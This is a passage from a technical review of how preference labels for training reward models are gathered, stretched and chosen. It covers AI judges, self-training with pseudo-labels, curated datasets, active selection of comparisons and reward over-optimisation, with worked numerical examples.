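Results are mixed on whether judges favour other models from their own family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human labels in several languages and finds favouritism in most pairings of a judge with its own or a related model. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a third marked its family down by 2.8%. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds no significant effect in any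 of three families after controlling for real differences in quality. This correction matters because a judge may prefer its own family's answers for being better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses.

This bias affects training differently from a contest between models. Both responses in a training pair usually come from the same policy, so neither gains an advantage from belonging to the judge's model family. But one may sound slightly more like the judge, and favouring such responses over many rounds would move the policy towards the judge's style. Gorbett and Shirazi's method is especially exposed to this drift because it directly rewards text to which the second model assigns high probability. They saw no such drift, but they did not test long training runs.

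### Whose judgement the labels carry

Anthropic's sixteen principles fill about a page and don't specify what a wise or ethical person would say about every subject, so the model has to work out what they mean in each case from its training data. A policy trained on the labels may therefore inherit values that its developers never chose. Lee and colleagues warn that RLAIF could pass on a labeller's biases and amplify them. For high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

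Bai and colleagues reply that every assistant follows some set of principles, even if nobody has written them down. Outsiders can read and criticise 16 sentences, but they can't easily work out which principles tens of thousands of human choices reflect. This is a fair point about the instructions, but not about the model's interpretation of them, which is as hard to inspect as the crowdworkers' reasons. Bai and colleagues also say that they chose the principles ad hoc and that a larger group of stakeholders should revise them.

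Agreement among AI judges is not a good check on their values. Language models often agree with one another, but *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* argues that this consensus is not the same as agreement with people. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used a panel of three leading models to judge answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the panel's agreement with human annotators was 0.50 when the judges were weighted equally and 0.55 after the researchers weighted them to match people better.

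People often disagree with each other on contested questions, and a single AI label hides this. A soft label of 0.5 could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups hold strong and opposite views. To address this, *Who Should We Listen to More?* simulates people with different preferences and uses a limited number of human labels on the comparisons where they should most improve how well the training data represents those people. It labels the remaining comparisons with probabilities from an AI, then trains on both kinds of label with DPO.

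## Stretching a small labelled set by self-training

In self-training, a reward model labels some of its own training data. Developers fit it to a small set of human comparisons, then use it to predict the preferred response in pairs that nobody has judged. They keep its most confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, add them to the human labels, train again and repeat. RLTHF ended with a step of this kind.

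### How a confident error spreads

Suppose a reward model gives an answer one point for being correct and one point for every 100 words. The people who labelled its few training comparisons cared only about correctness, but the correct answer was usually longer, so the model learned to reward length too. It then labels four new pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and keeps any label with at least 80% confidence under the Bradley–Terry formula.

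| The wrong answer is | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words shorter | right, 88%, kept | right, 92%, kept |
| the same length | right, 73%, dropped | right, 73%, dropped |
| 200 words longer | wrong, 73%, dropped | wrong, 88%, kept |
| 300 words longer | wrong, 88%, kept | wrong, 97%, kept |

The first round keeps one right label and one wrong one. Each has 88% confidence, so each changes the weights with a strength of 0.12. Their effects on the correctness weight cancel, while their effects on the length weight add up to 0.12 × (1 + 3) = 0.48. With a step size of 1, the length weight rises to 1.48 and the correctness weight stays at 1. The human comparisons don't counter this at first, because the model already fits them. In the second round, another wrong label passes the threshold, and the model gives its original mistake higher confidence. The pair of equal length,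 which would train the model to favour correctness, never passes the threshold.

Self-training can spread useful patterns as well as errors. If correct answers usually show their working, a model that recognises correct answers will learn to score answers with working more highly, and can then use this to judge pairs it was unsure about. Self-training therefore depends on the first confident labels being mostly right.

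A higher confidence threshold keeps out more wrong labels, but the labels that pass change the current model less. When the model is 99% confident in a label, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the model's logit has a magnitude of only 0.01.

### A sixteenth of the labels

In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on language models. They used an 80% threshold and restarted each round from the original language model, so the pseudo-labels were new to the model being trained. For the two larger models, they took a public mixture of about 700,000 comparisons and hid most of the labels. The smallest model, PairRM, was already a reward model and received no further labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

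| Model | Labels kept | Before self-training | After three rounds | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, 0.4B | none | 58.0 | 70.1 | – |
| Gemma, 2B | 175,000 (1/4) | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 43,750 (1/16) | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |

With a sixteenth of the labels, the Llama model came within about two points of full supervision. But most of the hidden labels would have added little, since the model scored 83.7 when trained on a quarter of the labels without self-training. He et al. started from a sixteenth because a quarter left so little room for improvement. The fairer estimate is that self-training replaced about 131,000 labels, the difference between a sixteenth and a quarter of the dataset, which is a fourfold saving. The three rounds of self-training together took about as much training as one pass over the full dataset. AI systems had produced some of the labels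 saved, such as those from UltraFeedback.

Results on the hard chat questions show that self-training can either leave a model's confident errors in place or reduce them. He and colleagues attribute the low scores to length, because the ordinary chat questions favour longer answers and the hard ones favour simpler ones. The Gemma model got 36% of the hard questions right before self-training, worse than guessing, and 36% afterwards. Even with every label it reached only 37.5%, so it seems to have learned the same bias from the human and AI labels. The Llama model rose from 41% to 59%, compared with 65% with all labels. A larger model can evidently unlearn some of its early mistakes by training on its own labels, perhaps because it learns something more general from its confident labels on easier pairs.

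### Skywork's human-checked core

He et al. added no human labels after the first round, whereas *Skywork-Reward-V2* added some in each of eight rounds. Its pool of 40 million public pairs already had labels, mostly automatic ones, so the reward model was used to select which labels to trust.

The researchers began with 80,000 pairs from their previous dataset. For each pair, language models wrote down the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user wanted, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators worked from these notes and could correct them. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult leading language models on other questions, but had to make the final decision themselves. They gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide.

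The guidelines and tools improved the reward model more than human judgement alone did. The model initially averaged 71.0 across benchmarks. Pairs checked by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. It reached 72.1 when the checkers also had the descriptions, and 74.2 when they had the tools as well. The researchers' "human annotation" is therefore partly the work of search engines and other AI systems.

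In each round, the reward model predicted the annotators' choices, and the researchers retrieved more new pairs similar to those it predicted poorly. If it gave the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the pool. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a p of 0.6 brought in four pairs and a p of 0.95 only one. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt, which brought the machine labels closer to the annotators' standards. On pairs with an objective answer, language models alone matched the verified human labels 75% of the time, and the full method 93%. On subjective pairs the figures were 63% and 84%.

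After about a million pairs, the human work stopped and the filtering became automatic. If the best reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, even at 51% confidence, the pair could stay without relabelling. If not, the language models chose the label, again with human examples in the prompt. A second filter used a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A label passed if it agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model or the language models.

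Such a low threshold can work because the existing label provides a second source of evidence. If existing labels are right 75% of the time, the reward model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then a label on which they agree is right 92% of the time. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. With two older Skywork models as the filter, the agreement rates were 71% and 60%, respectively.

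To separate quality from quantity, the researchers trained reward models on the same growing pool with different filters. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Existing labels, no filter | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Machine filter, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Machine filter, rejected labels reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided filter | 71.0 | 79.0 |
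| Human-guided filter, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Pairs kept by the human-guided filter produced a much better reward model than the larger unfiltered pool, so the gain came from quality. Adding more pairs also helped once the labels were good. Without human guidance, eight rounds of filtering added only three or four points. In another run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

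The team's stated pace implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human judgements, well under the paper's upper limit of 500,000. Those judgements would cost between $8,000 and $84,000 at the paper's prices and equal 0.3% to 0.5% of the 26 million pairs in the final training set. Much of the reward model's performance also comes from the machine labellers. These language models averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks when they voted together, while the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8.

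### Training on reasons as well as labels

A reward model can also learn from written reasons. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained one that gives its reasons before choosing between two responses. Written reasons from people are expensive, so the team first trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model to justify the label on a given pair of responses. They trained this model on 40,500 comparisons with human feedback.

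A separate model wrote reasons for a million labelled pairs from public datasets, and the researchers used these to train the reward model. The reward model then did three rounds of self-training on pairs from Stack Exchange. In each round it judged 750,000 pairs several times, took the majority verdict and kept the 500,000 pairs with the most confident verdicts, while the separate model supplied the reasons. Keeping 300,000 or 700,000 pairs gave worse results, as expected from the trade-off between clean and informative labels.

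Most of the improvement came from including reasons with the labels. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench when it self-trained on labels with reasons, and 80.4% when it self-trained on labels without them. A similar model trained on the same million labels, without self-training or reasons, scored 79.2%, so the pseudo-labels alone added about 1.2 points.

The human feedback mattered even though it covered so few pairs. In a smaller test with 100,000 labelled pairs, reasons from the trained 14-billion-parameter model gave a score of 74.3%, compared with 66.2% for reasons from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had not been trained on the feedback. The system still relies on the million public labels, some of them from AI judges. Without them, its score fell to 82.6%.

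Wang and colleagues also report that with 1,000 science and mathematics comparisons, their model beat one trained from scratch by 17.1 points. But those comparisons came from HelpSteer3, the dataset that supplied the human reasons, so the task wasn't entirely new to the system.

Reasons written this way can't reveal a wrong pseudo-label, because the writer is told which response won and has to justify that choice whether or not it is correct. The automatic checks on the reasons cover their length and format, and whether they mention the predicted label.

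### Replies in ordinary conversations

Self-training adds no new human judgement, but chatbot users provide some every day when they complain, correct mistakes or occasionally say thank you. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 186,000 such reactions for *WildReward* from WildChat, a public set of conversations between people and chatbots.

In a sample of 10,000 replies, an open OpenAI model found no clear feedback in 82%, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. It sorted the replies in the full dataset into five levels, from rejection to clear satisfaction, and the researchers dropped the unclear middle level. They trained the reward model to predict the probability that a reply would be above each of the four remaining levels except the highest. A response's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6 out of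 4.

Each user reply rates one response, so no one has to compare two. With 8 billion parameters, WildReward scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on the same language model scored 70.1%. On Chatbot Arena votes, WildReward was well behind, with 62.5% against 70.6%. With the same amount of data, reward models trained on replies from ten times as many users did consistently better.

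Some of the signal comes from the OpenAI model rather than from users, because the sorting instructions allowed it to judge a response's quality for itself when the user's reply was unclear. Peng and colleagues also counted some unclear replies as positive if the user had praised a response on the same topic within two turns. This added about 12,300 positive examples, an increase of 29%, which implies about 55,000 in total. Positive examples make up nearly a third of the dataset, but only one in 18 of the clear reactions in the original sample was positive, so much of the positive feedback must come from looser evidence than explicit praise.

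Users are also wrong in predictable ways. Some complained when the chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. The researchers noticed this while reading 200 examples themselves, then had the OpenAI model find and correct such cases. It corrected 572, about 0.3% of the data. Without those corrections, the reward model's accuracy at preferring justified refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. Because the few hundred errors all favoured answering over refusing, the reward model learned to prefer answers to almost any request.

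### Errors the model is sure of

A confidence threshold can't remove wrong labels that the model is as confident about as its correct ones. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) gives an example from another field. A small model labelled product attributes by taking the consensus of seven of its own answers, and its accuracy fell when it trained on those labels. The researchers suspect that the seven answers were nearly identical, so the consensus mostly repeated the model's early mistakes.

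Votes work better when their errors vary. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward model's current votes with its labels from earlier rounds. If the current votes average −0.2, slightly favouring the first response, and the past labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.3 and the second response wins. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 73.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 72.5% when trained on existing labels and 70.9% before either kind of training. It also depended less on the order of the responses, a bias that repeated sampling can expose. The method needs no new human labels, but the starting model had already been through Qwen's own training. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that closely related answers can produce a false consensus.

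Another approach is to correct the confidence estimates themselves. *PerSPL* (2026) does this repeatedly, using only human-labelled comparisons. In the worked example, this would reveal the bias towards length only if some of those comparisons included a long wrong answer. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) proves that there is a best score at which to divide good responses from bad ones, provided the model already separates the two by a sufficient margin.

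A small trusted set can also be used to measure a reward model's bias. Suppose the model picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People judge 500 of those pairs and pick the longer answer 60% of the time, while the model picks it 70% of the time on those same 500. Subtracting the 10-point difference gives an estimate that people would pick the longer answer in 60% of all 10,000 pairs. Prediction-powered inference is based on this kind of correction, and *ABC-Align* (2026) adapts it to training language models.

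The size of the human sample limits how precise the correction can be. If the people and the model disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human judgements alone. The 10,000 machine labels would add only about as much precision as 100 more human judgements. ABC-Align deliberately leaves some of the bias in place to make the estimate much less noisy.

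Work on reasoning problems gives some support to Skywork's approach of asking people about the pairs the model gets wrong. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), wrong pseudo-labels were the main cause of collapse during training. The researchers corrected different subsets of them on a fixed budget, and training still collapsed unless they chose the errors whose correction would most change what the model learned. Training on those corrected labels alone, without the remaining pseudo-labels, still improved performance strongly. The researchers knew in this test which labels were wrong, whereas a developer would have to find them.

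## Choosing which comparisons to ask for: DeepMind's exploration study

In active learning, a partly trained model helps decide which examples people should label next. Skywork's researchers did some of this when they looked for pairs like those their reward model had predicted poorly. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report the largest saving so far in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They project that the saving would grow to a factor of 1,000 with a million comparisons.

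The DeepMind researchers started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through fine-tuning but not RLHF. They used each of 200,000 training prompts once, in batches of 64. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, scored the two responses to each prompt in place of human judges. The Bradley–Terry formula turned the scores into the probability that one response would be preferred, and a random draw with that probability decided the choice. The same simulated judge then compared each trained model with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

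### Four ways to collect comparisons

The study compares four algorithms, which differ in who writes the responses, how often training happens and how the judge's two responses are chosen.

| Algorithm | Responses come from | Training happens | The judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting model | once, after all the comparisons | two random responses |
| Periodic | the latest retrained model | from scratch, every 25,600 comparisons | two random responses |
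| Online | the current policy | after every 64 comparisons | a random two of 16 responses |
| Information-directed | the current policy | after every 64 comparisons | the most informative two of 16 |

Offline comparisons become less relevant as the policy's responses diverge from the starting model's. Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022 were a form of periodic training. Shorter periods work better but require more retraining. The online algorithm avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing reward model and policy slightly after each batch.

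Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get much worse. DeepMind's remedy is to add a small positive constant, called the affirmative nudge, to the strength of each update. Suppose the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating B. The ordinary update raises A's probability with strength 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. It then reverses the pair and lowers B's probability with strength 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. A nudge of 0.05, for example, would change these strengths to 0.25 and −0.15, so training would encourage good responses slightly more than it discouraged bad ones.

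Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why. One possibility is that an upward push on a token weakens as its probability approaches 1, while a downward push stays near full strength as the probability approaches 0. With equal and opposite signals, much of training might go toward suppressing text that the model already rarely writes. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

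### An ensemble of 100 reward heads

A single reward model gives one probability for each pair, which doesn't show why the model is uncertain. A prediction of 50% could mean that the responses are equally good, in which case either label is equally likely, or that the model hasn't yet learned to tell them apart.

To distinguish the two cases, the researchers added an ensemble of 100 scoring heads to the reward model. If all 100 give A a 50% chance, the variance of their predictions is zero and there is no point in asking. If half give A a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. The judge's answer would then show which half is closer to the truth and provide about 0.53 bits of information.

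Heads trained on the same comparisons could easily make the same predictions. To prevent this, each head adds the output of a small network with fixed random weights to the output of a second network trained on the comparisons. Training cancels out the random differences between heads where the comparisons give enough evidence, but elsewhere the differences remain and the heads disagree.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm calculates the variance for every pair and sends the judge the pair with the highest variance.

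One prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from foods such as lettuce and celery expresses negative or positive sentiment. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would teach the reward model almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers.

The researchers picked these examples using the heads' initial weights, before any training on comparisons. The heads contained no information about preferences yet, so their disagreement mostly reflects how different the two responses' features are. Selecting for disagreement therefore avoids near-duplicates, but the responses may not differ in substance. In the other published example, about why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933, both responses in the highest-variance pair give the same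 reason. One supports it with bullet points and the other with a quotation, so a choice between them would mainly reveal a preference about presentation.

### Online training and question choice

The tenfold saving combines the effects of training online and choosing which responses to compare. The plain online algorithm helps separate them, because it also samples 16 responses from the current policy but picks two at random for comparison. The difference between the two online algorithms is therefore a fairly clean measure of the effect of that choice, though not a perfect one, because the judged pair also helps train the policy, and a more varied pair may be a better training example whatever its label.

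Asghari and colleagues show this difference only as curves and don't state how many labels each part saved. According to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the curves show that periodic and plain online training both beat offline training but fall short of the full method. These savings multiply, so if online training alone had cut the number of labels by a factor of three, choosing the questions would account for another factor of about 3.3.

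The periodic curve is little help in judging the headline result, because its first retraining comes after 25,600 comparisons and the full method had already matched the offline result by 20,000. Retraining every 5,000 comparisons would be a stronger baseline.

The online algorithms differ from the offline one in how they train the policy, as well as in when the comparisons arrive. Offline training updates the policy on two random responses to each prompt. Online training also uses the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of 16, and after each labelled batch it trains on another 64 prompts without new labels from the judge. Counting each order of a pair separately, the policy learns from eight pairs per label online and two offline. An offline run could use a reward model in much the same way, so some of the saving may come from more thorough policy training.

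The reward model seems important. When the researchers updated the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, their best online version was only somewhat better than offline RLHF. This may be because direct training can't use responses that nobody has judged.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that each comparison costs $1.30, so using 180,000 fewer labels would save $234,000. But the researchers developed all four algorithms by trial and error, with free labels from the simulated judge. They also say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. A developer using human labelers would probably need trial runs, and ten runs of 20,000 comparisons would use as many labels as the offline baseline.

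Online collection also has to be done one batch at a time. At 64 comparisons per batch, 20,000 comparisons take 313 batches. If each judgement took 15 minutes, as it did for Lv and colleagues' research reports, collection would take at least 78 hours, even with 64 experts working at the same time.

### The projected 1,000-fold gain

To project the saving beyond their data, Asghari and colleagues fitted this formula to the win rates of the offline and information-directed algorithms:

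w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b).

Here n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. The exponent b controls how quickly the win rate approaches 100%. Two algorithms have the same win rate when

(n_offline / a_offline)^(b_offline) = (n_directed / a_directed)^(b_directed).

On logarithmic scales, this is a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two exponents. The researchers give two points on it: 20,000 directed comparisons match 200,000 offline ones, and a million match a billion. The slope is therefore log(5,000) / log(50), or about 2.2. At that slope, each tenfold increase in directed comparisons makes the ratio of offline to directed comparisons about 15 times larger.

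The projection is very sensitive to the ratio. The table starts from the tenfold saving at 20,000 comparisons and extends it to a million.

| Ratio of exponents | Saving at a million comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 71-fold |
| 1.8 | 230-fold |
| 2.2 | about 1,000-fold |
| 2.5 | 3,500-fold |

A modest error in either exponent could therefore change the result severalfold. The million directed comparisons are at least five times as many as the researchers collected, and the billion offline comparisons are 5,000 times as many.

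The formula also fails for small numbers of comparisons. As n approaches zero, the predicted win rate falls without limit, although an untrained policy would tie with itself at 50%. The two quoted points imply that the fitted curves cross at about 2,800 comparisons, below which offline training would be better. That could be true, but more likely the formula describes only part of each curve.

The formula assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every time, given enough comparisons. In the same team's earlier experiments, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which the researchers attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If offline training levels off below the win rate that directed training reaches with a million comparisons, no number of offline comparisons would match it. The calculated saving would then be infinite, but that would reflect the offline method's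 ceiling rather than how much directed training had learned. At $1.30 each, a billion offline comparisons would cost $1.3 billion, so hardly any developer would be choosing between those and a million directed ones.

The tenfold saving at 20,000 comparisons was measured and is much better supported. But a single simulated judge both labelled the training data and scored the results, so a policy that learned the judge's quirks would score higher.

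### Questions that are uncertain but not useful

Several of the same researchers had tested the choice of comparisons on its own two years earlier. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model, with an ensemble of ten heads. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the algorithm chose two for a simulated judge to compare. The researchers then measured how well the reward model picked the best of 100 responses. With about 3,000 comparisons, the best selection method performed as well as random selection did with 30,000. Online training of the language model could not have contributed to this reduction, because the model never changed.

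That best method was double Thompson sampling, not the maximum-variance rule used in 2026. The earlier paper calls that rule infomax, and found that it did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes the response that this head scores highest. It repeats this until it has a different second response, and the judge then compares the two.

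Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax wasted questions on responses that had no chance of being chosen. The heads' predictions may differ on whether the 60th-best response is better than the 70th, but the answer doesn't help pick the best of 100. The 2026 study returned to maximum variance without reporting a test against double Thompson sampling. The problem may be smaller in that study because the policy keeps improving and writes fewer bad responses.

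*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows theoretically that optimistic methods, which favour responses that might turn out to be very good, can waste questions in another way. In the paper's simplest example, one response has a true reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. The VPO method measures uncertainty about each response relative to a fixed reference point, which in this case can be the good response.

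Suppose the judge has not yet seen the good response. The gap between it and each bad response is uncertain, so the optimistic policy favours the bad ones. VPO then draws both responses for the next comparison from this policy and compares the two bad ones, which gives no information about the gap. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays far from optimal for up to ½ · exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds, and with β = 0.05 it is over 200 million.

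Always drawing one of the two responses from the reference model doesn't solve the problem, because if that model mostly writes bad responses, the other response nearly always wins and the labels carry little information. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the latest policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that the resulting losses grow only polynomially with the quantities involved, though the proof assumes a fixed list of possible responses and no prompts.

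DeepMind's rule should avoid both traps as long as the relevant responses are among the 16. After a few comparisons between the two bad responses, the heads would agree about that pair and disagree more about the good one. They would also agree that a good response beats an obviously bad one, so the algorithm would not keep requesting that comparison. But it can't select a good response that the policy never generates.

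### Near-ties

In Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, the goal is to predict the winner of every pair in a fixed pool. A large uncertainty about the score gap is harmless if the sign of the gap is already clear. For example, an estimated gap of 2.0 ± 1.5 leaves little doubt about the winner, while 0.2 ± 0.5 leaves a lot. Their rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

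margin of error − |estimated gap|.

This is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the rule chooses the second even though its margin of error is smaller.

The rule can save many labels when only a few pairs are hard. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a gap of ε and the rest with a gap of 1. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps collecting labels for every pair until the hardest one is settled. The new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. For a related algorithm, Zhao and Jun also prove a limit on the number of labels that depends on the actual gaps in the pool, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

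The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. In the main experiment, the researchers likewise fitted a linear reward to frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using Anthropic's comparisons. The labels came from people, unlike those in DeepMind's studies. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward predicted held-out choices more accurately when the researchers' rule selected the comparisons than when they were selected at random or by any of four other methods. It was also better at choosing the best of eight responses, although some of those differences could be chance.

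However, RLHF doesn't quite need every pair ranked correctly. Confusing two responses of nearly equal quality does little harm to the policy, and near-ties take many labels to settle. When the rewards of two responses differ by 0.1, a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better one only 52.5% of the time. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that it is still an open question how a reward model's accuracy affects the final policy.

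### Large gaps: ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that the best pairs for training a policy were those in which one response was much better than the other. They collected responses from 30 open language models and used an ensemble to choose two per prompt for an AI judge. They trained a policy with DPO, and separately a new reward model, on the dataset from each selection method. Two of their own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, aim to choose pairs with a large gap in quality. DRTS, for instance, picks the response that one head of the ensemble scores highest and the response that another head scores lowest.

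The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy figure is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model figure is for RewardBench 2. The researchers treat policy differences below 0.8 points and reward model differences below 2 points as noise.

| How pairs are chosen | Policy (DPO) | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
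| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Small Qwen model against large one, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new methods beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, so the paper claims the methods need one-sixth of the annotations. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full dataset.

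The best DPO policy, however, came from the method in the last row of the table, which used no labels. It always paired a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumed that the larger model's response was better. Labels therefore seem to have mattered less here than having a strong response to learn from and a weak one to avoid. But the active methods also worked well for reward models and for two alternatives to DPO, where the fixed Qwen pairing did much worse.

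These results can still fit the principle that a comparison teaches little to a model that can already predict the answer. Melikidze and colleagues used one reward model to choose the pairs and trained new models on the resulting data, so an answer the reward model could predict could still be informative to the new models. DPO also learns from the text of the responses, some of which came from models much larger than the 8-billion-parameter policy. In DeepMind's study, the policy wrote all the responses, so it had no stronger model's writing to learn from.

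### When random choice does as well

In the same table, random pairs produced better policies than infomax and double Thompson sampling, the two rules from DeepMind's 2024 study. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure of active selection in online DPO. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on labels from several reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random choice had higher win rates than active selection for all three policies tested (86% against 79%, 85% against 66%, and 69% against 65%). When a Skywork reward model was the judge, the two methods were within a point of each other for two policies, and random choice led by four points for the third.

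Active choice mainly helped when training was unstable. With two of the weaker judges, Gemma-2B's scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points under random choice, because some runs collapsed. Under active choice, the average change stayed within half a point. Each average covers only three runs, so one or two collapses could explain most of the difference.

The active method in this study is very different from DeepMind's. It first picks the prompts for which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the policy's own implied reward. Unpredictable text is a poor sign of unknown preferences, because a request for a poem can have thousands of plausible responses even when it is clear what readers like. The result is stronger evidence against this method than against ensembles.

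Oh and colleagues also object to the time spent choosing comparisons, which raised each cycle from 9 seconds to 181. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about ten cents. That matters when an AI label costs a cent, but with human labels at $1.30, the method would pay for itself if it saved one comparison every 13 cycles.

Selecting examples at random is also a strong baseline outside preference learning. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that active learning fails to beat random selection on various text-generation tasks with 100 to 500 examples. In the paper's own translation experiments, performance did not correlate with how informative or diverse the training examples were. The order of the examples and their interaction with the pretraining data had larger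 effects.

The benefit of choosing pairs may depend on how many useless pairs random choice would produce. DeepMind sampled all 16 responses from one policy, and its own example shows that two of them can be almost identical. ActiveUltraFeedback drew on 30 different models, so even random pairs usually differed meaningfully. One could test this by adding to DeepMind's comparison a fifth algorithm that discards near-duplicates and then picks two responses at random. If it matched the ensemble, most of the gain from choosing pairs would be available without estimating uncertainty.

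## Whether the savings survive when a model is trained on the result

Most of the savings described so far come from tests of reward models, or from experiments where a simulated judge both labels the training data and scores the results. Users see only the policy, so a reward model that reaches the usual benchmark score with a tenth of the labels helps a developer only if it also trains an equally good policy, which over-optimisation can prevent.

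### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) measured the effect without human labels, which would have been too expensive. Instead, a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a policy against each one. During optimisation, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

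For best-of-N, the gold score followed

gain = d · (α − β · d),

where d is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, and the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The constant α sets how fast the policy improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors catch up. The gain peaks at α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the best N is about 43 and the gain is 0.83. If better training data lowered β to 0.2, the best N would be about 1,400 and the gain 1.25. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula with log d in place of the second d.

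More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although α and β did not change in a simple way with the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one, but four times as much data gave a substantially higher score. Reusing labels may therefore not make up for having few of them, although *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a second pass sometimes helped. Askell and colleagues found that PMP helped with 500 comparisons, which is below Gao's threshold of about 2,000 and where help is most needed, but they did not train policies.

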